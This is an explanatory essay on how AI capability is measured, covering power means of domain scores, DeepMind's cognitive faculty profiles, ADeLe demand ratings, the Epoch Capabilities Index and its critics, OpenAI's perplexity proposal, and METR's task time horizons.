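M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The exponent p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score.

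Suppose a system scores 90% in five domains and 20% in the other five. Its arithmetic mean is 55%, its geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.2), or 42%, and its harmonic mean is 33%. If a system scores 55% in all ten domains, all three means are 55%. The difference between the means therefore shows how uneven a system's scores are.

To avoid choosing one value of p, Fourati averaged M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. The result was 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. (Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

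The 24% depends heavily on how the formula treats a score of zero. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of 0.0001%. With that floor, GPT-5's geometric mean across the domain scores in the table is 15%. With a floor of 1%, the geometric mean is 39% and the average over all values of p is about 36%. A test with a few dozen questions can't distinguish an ability of 0.0001% from one of 1%, so GPT-5's results provide no basis for choosing between these figures. The range of p also matters, since with Fourati's floor the average over p between 0 and 1 is about 45%.

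Fourati supports the lower figure by comparing it with results on other difficult tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and easier puzzles would have seemed to confirm the higher figure.

The objection still affects how large the gap to AGI appears. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean of its scores would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. This is a small step if abilities can replace one another, but it could be the most important improvement available if memory is a bottleneck.

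The right description depends on the task. A system needs to remember previous days to manage a month-long building project, but not to answer a single question about tax law. No single value of p is right for both tasks, which is a good reason to look at the profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* left open which tasks a general system must master. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose an answer based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They list ten faculties, eight of which are basic:

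- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses
- **Generation:** producing text, speech, movements and computer actions
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions
- **Metacognition:** knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- **Executive functions:** planning, suppressing impulses and switching between approaches

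The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues don't count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would measure it separately across all ten faculties.

They propose to test systems in three stages:

1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
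2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. Evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and draw a profile.

The resulting profile is norm-referenced, and its comparison group is broader than the skilled adults used in *Levels of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues describe two standards that work like levels, though they don't call them levels. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Falling short on a single faculty is enough to fail either standard, and most people would fail even the lower one. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person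 in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If skill is normally distributed and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the share is one in eleven. A system could therefore fail the median standard and still be more evenly capable than most adults.

The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems. Measuring real ones requires tests that did not exist for several faculties. In the blog post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition to create such tests, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June. It covered the five faculties with the fewest good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

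One of the winners in the executive functions category was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by its co-designer zxsimon, describes how models failed to change their plans. In one set of games, the player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building.

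In another set of games, teams of creatures fight and the player has to discover which creature beats which. Qwen3-30B, a small model, found an ideal match on its third turn, but then spent about ten turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. By the time it committed to the ideal match, the game had reversed the rules, and the model didn't look for a new match.

All five people who tried the games found them easy, but five testers are too few to give a model a percentile. zxsimon also acknowledges that Turn Bench doesn't resemble real use and doesn't show that its results hold when the wording changes. The games are better evidence of how a plan can fail than of how far a model is from human ability.

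### Rating tasks by what they demand

A percentile shows how a system compares with people, but it doesn't show which new tasks the system can do. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare the problem to predicting a high jumper's performance. An athlete who can clear two metres will probably clear 1.8 metres and fail at three. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts is much less useful if we don't know how high the bars were.

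*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method for measuring how much of each ability a question demands. Experts write a rubric for each ability that describes increasing levels of demand, with examples. A language model then uses the rubrics to rate every question in existing benchmarks. One question might demand a lot of factual knowledge but little planning. Evaluators can compare these ratings with the questions a system got right to estimate the level of demand at which its performance breaks down, and use that level to predict its success on new tasks.

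Prunty and colleagues argue that using language models to rate tests for language models is not circular, because the rating model only applies rubrics that contain human judgement, and because language models agree well with human experts at this kind of work.

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method to 18 abilities. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks demanded each ability. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for attention and for remembering to do something later, so the team dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demanded one ability often demanded others too.

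Prunty and colleagues' statistical model uses the margin, which is the system's level on an ability minus the question's demand for it. Leaving aside a constant that adjusts for overall difficulty, if a question demands only one ability, a margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of −2 gives 12%. When a question demands several abilities, a weak one can again be a bottleneck. Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 2 and falls short of another by 2. If strengths fully compensated for weaknesses, the margins would average to 0 and the chance would be 50%. The model instead gives more influence to the weaker ability, which lowers the chance to 21%.

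They chose the strength of this rule by simulating 20 artificial systems and checking how well the method recovered their abilities. The simulation used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them, so it shows that the method works if abilities combine in this way, but not whether they do so in real tasks.

Prunty and colleagues then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. The table gives the average estimate for each ability and the systems' average accuracy on the questions that required it.

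| Ability | Estimated level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (factual knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (using actions and objects to reach a goal) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
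| Object permanence (keeping track of objects out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

Prunty and colleagues conclude that planning and reasoning about actions and objects are the systems' main weaknesses. The evidence for this is less direct than the estimates suggest. The systems correctly answered 57.3% of the questions that required planning and 58.8% of those that required language. These shares are close because nearly every question required both, so the difference in the estimates comes from the demand ratings and the statistical model. The three lowest abilities were also the hardest to separate from the others. The rubrics define levels within each ability, so a 2 in planning isn't necessarily worse than a 4 in language.

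Comparisons between systems on the same ability are more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, reached 4.25 in planning, while the next best system reached 2.37. The systems differed much less in factual knowledge and language. The strongest system therefore stood out most in planning, even though Prunty and colleagues count planning among the group's weaknesses. The other systems included small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano, so the averages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

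The result also seems to conflict with the AGI score, in which GPT-5 received full marks for planning, but the two measures test planning differently, so a high score on one doesn't imply a high score on the other. Planning is worth only one of the 100 points in the AGI score, and the example task is a 14-day itinerary for three cities, which a system can write in one answer. Prunty and colleagues inferred planning from thousands of questions with different demands.

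A weakness in planning would affect many kinds of work. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six fields to divide 100 points among the five abilities that a "robot helper" would most need for each of their main activities. Planning was among the five most heavily weighted abilities overall, along with factual knowledge, working memory, language and memory for procedures. These weights measure how important an ability is for an activity, but not how much of it the activity demands. The suitability scores that Prunty and colleagues calculated from them can therefore help an employer choose which system to try first, but not judge whether that system is good enough.

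### What human tests can show about AI

Tests for humans can be short because human abilities tend to be correlated. If an adult is excellent at calculus, a psychologist can safely assume that the same person will remember today's meeting tomorrow. That assumption would be wrong for AI, since GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Evaluators therefore have to test each of an AI system's abilities separately, as both Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. propose.

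Even a test of a single ability can mislead. Many psychological tests are small and well known, so contamination is likely. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a model that passes a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching it to similar stories, then fails in a new situation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing the questions or using similar new ones, while Burnell and colleagues prefer private tests in several formats. Both precautions reduce the problem, but neither guarantees that a new question exercises the ability in a model the way it does in a person.

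The researchers disagree about whether a system should be allowed to work around a missing ability when it is tested. A system without long-term memory can keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can process at once, and a system that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing ability and will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, not how, so they would test it together with its built-in tools. They accept that this can make a harness look like intelligence, much as a calculator can make a person look better at arithmetic. They also note that a history test no longer measures a system's memory if the system can search the internet.

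Burnell and colleagues' approach is better for predicting what a system can do, provided that the tests are long enough for an unreliable workaround to fail. If a system with a notebook file remembers a client's preferences for six months, an employer has no reason to care that the model itself stored nothing. But a ten-minute test can't distinguish this system from one whose notes become useless after a week.

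A list of human abilities may also be a poor fit for AI systems. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will turn out not to matter for AI and that AI systems will have others that people lack. They describe their framework as a starting point, and it already includes the ability to take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. zxsimon doubts that language models have cognitive abilities, because the term implies a mind, but accepts that they behave in ways that people would call cognitive in a human. Evaluators can leave open whether models have minds, because measuring a capability level requires only the behaviour.

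It is harder to tell whether a system's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour at work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test scores to their professional success, but zxsimon points out that little such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real tasks, and say that a cognitive profile can't replace testing a system on the work it will do. Until that evidence exists, a low score is more informative than a high one. A system that can't recall yesterday's instructions, even with its tools, will fail at any job that depends on them, but one that passes a memory test may still fail for other reasons.

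## Single scores computed from many benchmarks

A cognitive profile keeps abilities separate, but people who follow AI progress often want one number per model. Averaging each model's benchmark scores doesn't give comparable numbers, because evaluators rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks. If a model from 2021 has results only on easy tests and a model from 2026 only on hard ones, the older model could have the higher average. Item response theory can put such models on one scale by estimating model ability and benchmark difficulty together.

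### How item response theory works

In human testing, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between ability and difficulty. Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This formula gives an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point.

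For example, take a benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 3 should score 50%, one at 4 should score 73%, one at 5 should score 88%, and one at 6 should score 95%. Each model is one unit more capable than the last, but the gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 7 as the benchmark saturates. If the slope were 2, the model at 4 would score 88%, so a steeper benchmark separates similar models better, but over a narrower range of capabilities.

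The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them through shared benchmarks. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. Suppose also that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. Set the old benchmark's difficulty at 0.

1. A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0.
2. B scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2.
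3. B scores 27% on the new benchmark, which is what a model one unit below the difficulty would score. The new benchmark's difficulty is therefore 3.
4. C scores 73% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4.

C is four units above A, although they never took the same test. With real data the scores don't agree this neatly, so a computer calculates the values that best fit all of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

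Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted all the values together to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because including them produced more implausibly high or low estimates.

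The scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

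Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which uses Bayesian statistics to give each model a range of plausible values around its score. A model now needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, because results near 0% or 100% give little information about the model's capability. A model's ECI can change without the model being retested, because results from other models alter the benchmarks' estimated difficulties.

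| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The scores for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and Astra's score comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model. Epoch AI estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and the end of 2025, roughly twice as fast as before. In September 2026, it estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra came about 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, so progress on the index has stayed close to that trend.

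A single score predicts a model's benchmark results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors show that models specialise to some extent. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

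Researchers disagree about how many numbers are needed to describe a model's capabilities fully. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found a single general factor in language models' results, another that found two factors and a third that found three. It attributes the disagreement mainly to the choice of models and tests. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores by domain, which are more useful than its general index, the ECI, to someone choosing a model for one kind of work. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field.

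### What ten points mean

Ten ECI points are half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about eight months of progress at the recent rate. How much a ten-point gain raises a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Ten points change little on a nearly saturated benchmark. When ECI rises from 160 to 170, the formula gives an increase in the expected ARC-AGI score from about 95.5% to 99.4%.

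A ten-point difference doesn't correspond to any percentage of improvement, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score is 19% higher than GPT-4's on the ECI and 66% higher on Ho and colleagues' original scale, but neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

A ten-point increase also doesn't indicate which new tasks a model can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as the drawback of combining so many benchmarks, since Epoch AI doesn't tie the index to a quantity people can interpret directly. For example, a company couldn't look up the ECI at which a system can run its payroll.

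Epoch AI claims that its index has a linear scale. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When the index launched, for instance, a five-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can complete.

### Lewis's objection

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) denies that the index or any other measure gives an interval scale of AI capability. He accepts that a model with a higher score is probably better. But to say that a model was a big step, or that progress is accelerating, one has to know that equal differences in score represent equal improvements.

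Lewis's first reason is that the distances between models depend on the choice of a logistic curve. On that curve, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark takes nearly five times as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%, while on a straight line the two gains take the same amount. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the choice mostly affects the distances between similar models, not the broad trend.

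He is more concerned about the benchmarks. The method assumes that all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the results determine only the order of the models. The assumption is doubtful because people design benchmarks to separate the models of their time. Suppose AI progress slowed and researchers responded with tests that detect ever finer differences. If the curves didn't have the assumed shape, the index could still rise steadily.

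Lewis's third reason would apply even to a perfect index, which would measure the ability to answer benchmark questions but not how that ability relates to skill at programming or mathematics. A model that beats another in 999 of 1,000 programming contests isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming, since a model with a small but consistent advantage could win nearly every contest.

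Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step less noticeable, or that sparse data had made the estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the distances come from the modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's impressions.

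METR estimated that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the length of tasks it could complete half the time, was 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a larger advance than all previous AI progress combined. The two models are much closer together on the ECI, which is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon. Lewis therefore regards the steady rise of the ECI and the exponential rise of time horizons as essentially the same trend plotted on different scales.

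### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues found an apparent acceleration in 2024. The best models improved by 0.35 units a year on their original scale before April and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. The researchers considered reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced later that year, a likely cause of faster progress. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in an average of 38% of cases.

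Lewis offers another explanation. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks at which reasoning models are strongest. These benchmarks also had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as the older ones. The index may have started to measure something that the new models happened to be good at. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could have produced the same pattern.

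Epoch AI found the same acceleration in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML alone. Lewis replies that these checks may share the flaw, since the METR tasks used to measure time horizons also change in kind as they get longer. An evaluator could test his explanation by giving models from before and after 2024 a fixed set of tasks unrelated to mathematics or programming. If progress on those tasks also accelerated, the new benchmarks could not fully explain the acceleration.

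### Whether successful predictions answer the objection

A commenter on Lewis's essay defended the index by arguing that it predicts other results, much as psychologists cite correlations between mental tests to justify intelligence tests. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest. Their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The science benchmark GPQA accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

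This is good evidence that the index measures something broader than skill at particular tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, provides a smaller check. It measured capability gaps in ECI points, then repeated the analysis with a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis where the data allowed. The results for two of its hypotheses had the same direction on both indexes, which supports the ECI's ordering of models more than the distances between them.

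Accurate predictions cannot show that the distances between scores are right. If every ECI score were replaced with 2^(ECI/10), Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 8,192, GPT-5 would score 32,768 and GPT-6 Astra would score about 106,000. The new scores would predict benchmark results and time horizons exactly as well as the old ones, because anyone could convert them back. But the gap between GPT-5 and Astra, which is 17 points on the ECI compared with 20 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would become about three times the size of that earlier gap.

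Even so, some scales are more sensible than others. Lewis grants that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. He also notes that physicists eventually developed a true temperature scale from thermometers that disagreed, and thinks something similar could happen for AI. For now, he recommends asking about specific effects and regards economic measures as the least bad summary. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones or zones of capability, and putting models' outputs side by side to show how much they have improved.

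Despite this objection, capability levels can still be used as milestones. A level that begins at an ECI of 160 would contain the same models if the scores and the cutoff were converted to any other scale that kept the models in the same order. But whether a model is halfway to that level would depend on the scale.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

An older dispute shows the same problem on a single task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that smaller language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. An arithmetic answer usually earned a point only if it was completely right. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3 models' answers were from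 the correct ones, the improvement with size looked gradual.

Suppose that an answer has five digits and that a model gets each one right independently.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

When accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70%, the share of completely correct answers increases by only 14 percentage points. When it rises from 70% to 90%, the share increases by 42 points. Someone who looks only at complete answers would therefore see the model suddenly go from hardly being able to add to being useful.

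Both measures describe the model correctly. A shopkeeper needs the whole sum to be right, so the sudden improvement is real for her, but a researcher who wants to predict that improvement should count the correct digits. The models in the dispute are long out of date, but the same problem still applies to capability levels. If a level requires complete success on a long task, models may seem to make no progress towards it until shortly before they reach it.

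### The proposal to compare models by perplexity

Perplexity measures even smaller improvements than counting digits. It is based on how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text it hasn't seen. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a common measure for AI developers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he also wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

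For a text of N tokens, let p₁ to pₙ, with n = N, be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / N

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a log-perplexity of 1.39, and one that always gives it 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better, and 0 would mean perfect prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. The second model has a perplexity of 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

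OpenAI measured its models on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of their training data. The table also gives each value as a typical probability (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The descriptions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
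|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | 45% or more | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematics problems |
| about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | further transformative abilities (expected) |

These figures suggest that small improvements in prediction can accompany large changes in what a model can do. But OpenAI matched most of the abilities to the values after the fact, using its own models and data. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because OpenAI published it in advance, though "transformative" could mean many things.

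Pachocki doesn't claim that equal drops in log-perplexity represent equal gains in capability. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a minimum above 0, but nobody knows what it is. His explanation, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, is that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this minimum. If the minimum were 0.50, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error. If it were 0.65, the same improvement would remove nearly two-thirds. Lewis had already argued in August that prediction error is a real quantity but has no simple relation to general capability.

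Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. A model could predict a widespread false belief very well because the belief appears in many texts. This is a serious objection to using perplexity to decide which model people should trust. It matters less when perplexity is used to limit development, since a model can be dangerous without being accurate about everything.

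Microsoft's AI chief objects that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, which is a problem for any shared limit. Companies divide text into tokens differently. A model whose errors add up to 800 over a text of 1,000 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.80, but a model with the same total error has a log-perplexity of 1.00 if it divides the text into 800 tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct this, but a company whose models had trained on code similar to the test would still have an advantage. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and believes that developers could find comparable measures if they agreed to be open about their results.

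Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity would have missed much of the progress from reasoning models, and a company could stay within a limit based on perplexity alone while its systems became far more capable. This is a good reason to include other measurements, as he proposes, but those could bring back the benchmark problems he hoped to avoid.

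The proposal doesn't include a first limit. Pachocki says certain progress should come before developers go further, and his example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he doesn't specify how to measure that progress or who would verify it.

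## Tasks timed by how long people take

An employer can't tell from an ECI score or a perplexity what work a model can do. The research group METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do a task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, it should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which might be only ten minutes on a two-hour task.

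### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Five of the tasks show the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | choose which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| 1 minute | find a simple fact on Wikipedia |
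| 9 minutes | find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | rewrite parts of a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, and they knew the field but not the particular project. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
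2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task produces a score, the agent has to reach a threshold based on human performance.
3. The researchers fit a logistic curve to each agent's results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
4. They find the task length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

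The formula for the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Related tasks count for less. For example, four variants of one task each get half the normal weight.

Epoch AI's index uses the same kind of curve but estimates difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people. METR's result is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which is generally true of its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success.

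### What higher reliability costs

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the curve's slope, β. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β × (ln 289 − ln 27) must equal ln 4, and β is about 0.58. The curve then implies a task length for any other success rate.

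| Required success rate | Task length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | 7 minutes | extrapolation |
| 95% | 2 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | 7 seconds | extrapolation |

The last rows go beyond what the data can support. Kwa and colleagues said they had too few tasks to confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95%. A handful of short tasks with unclear instructions would keep any agent below 99%. Horizons at high success rates also depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If an agent with the same 50% horizon had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, its 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes instead of 7 seconds.

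The slope for Opus 4.5 is doubtful. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times shorter. If the ratio were five, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 58 minutes and a 95% horizon of about 9 minutes. METR later tried giving all models one shared slope, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than separate slopes did. Part of the unusually large gap between the two horizons for Opus 4.5 may therefore be noise.

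Even so, the example shows how much a model may have to improve to become more reliable. Suppose a level requires 80% success on tasks of 289 minutes, and a model with this slope succeeds at half of them. To reach the level, its 50% horizon would have to rise almost elevenfold, to about 52 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate in METR's latest update, that would take about a year. A single doubling would raise the model's success rate on these tasks from 50% to only 60%.

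An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks overall, but it can do some of them almost every time and others almost never. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that when an agent repeated a task, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the results had depended only on task length and chance, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. A company that knows which tasks the agent does consistently well could get much better reliability than the horizon suggests.

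The horizon curve combines these differences between tasks with the risk of failing partway through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which uses both of METR's public sets of individual results, concludes that the curve alone can't separate the two. Researchers need repeated attempts at the same task to separate them.

### From seconds to a working day

Kwa and colleagues tested models released from 2019 to 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The researchers were more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's result but changes the trend much less.

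"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" compares 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 with 32 by o1 to find out what had improved. GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair to o1, because it failed on harder tasks. Still, it suggests that o1 could complete longer tasks partly because it was better at noticing and correcting mistakes, and not just because it made fewer.

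METR (2026) then introduced Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks. It didn't retest the models from before 2023. When it combined their old results with the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as with the original tasks. The added tasks made some estimates less uncertain. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours on the original set, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours on the new one.

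The table shows how far the 50% horizon had risen by May 2026. The GPT-2 figure is from Kwa and colleagues, the next four are from Lee, and the last is from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
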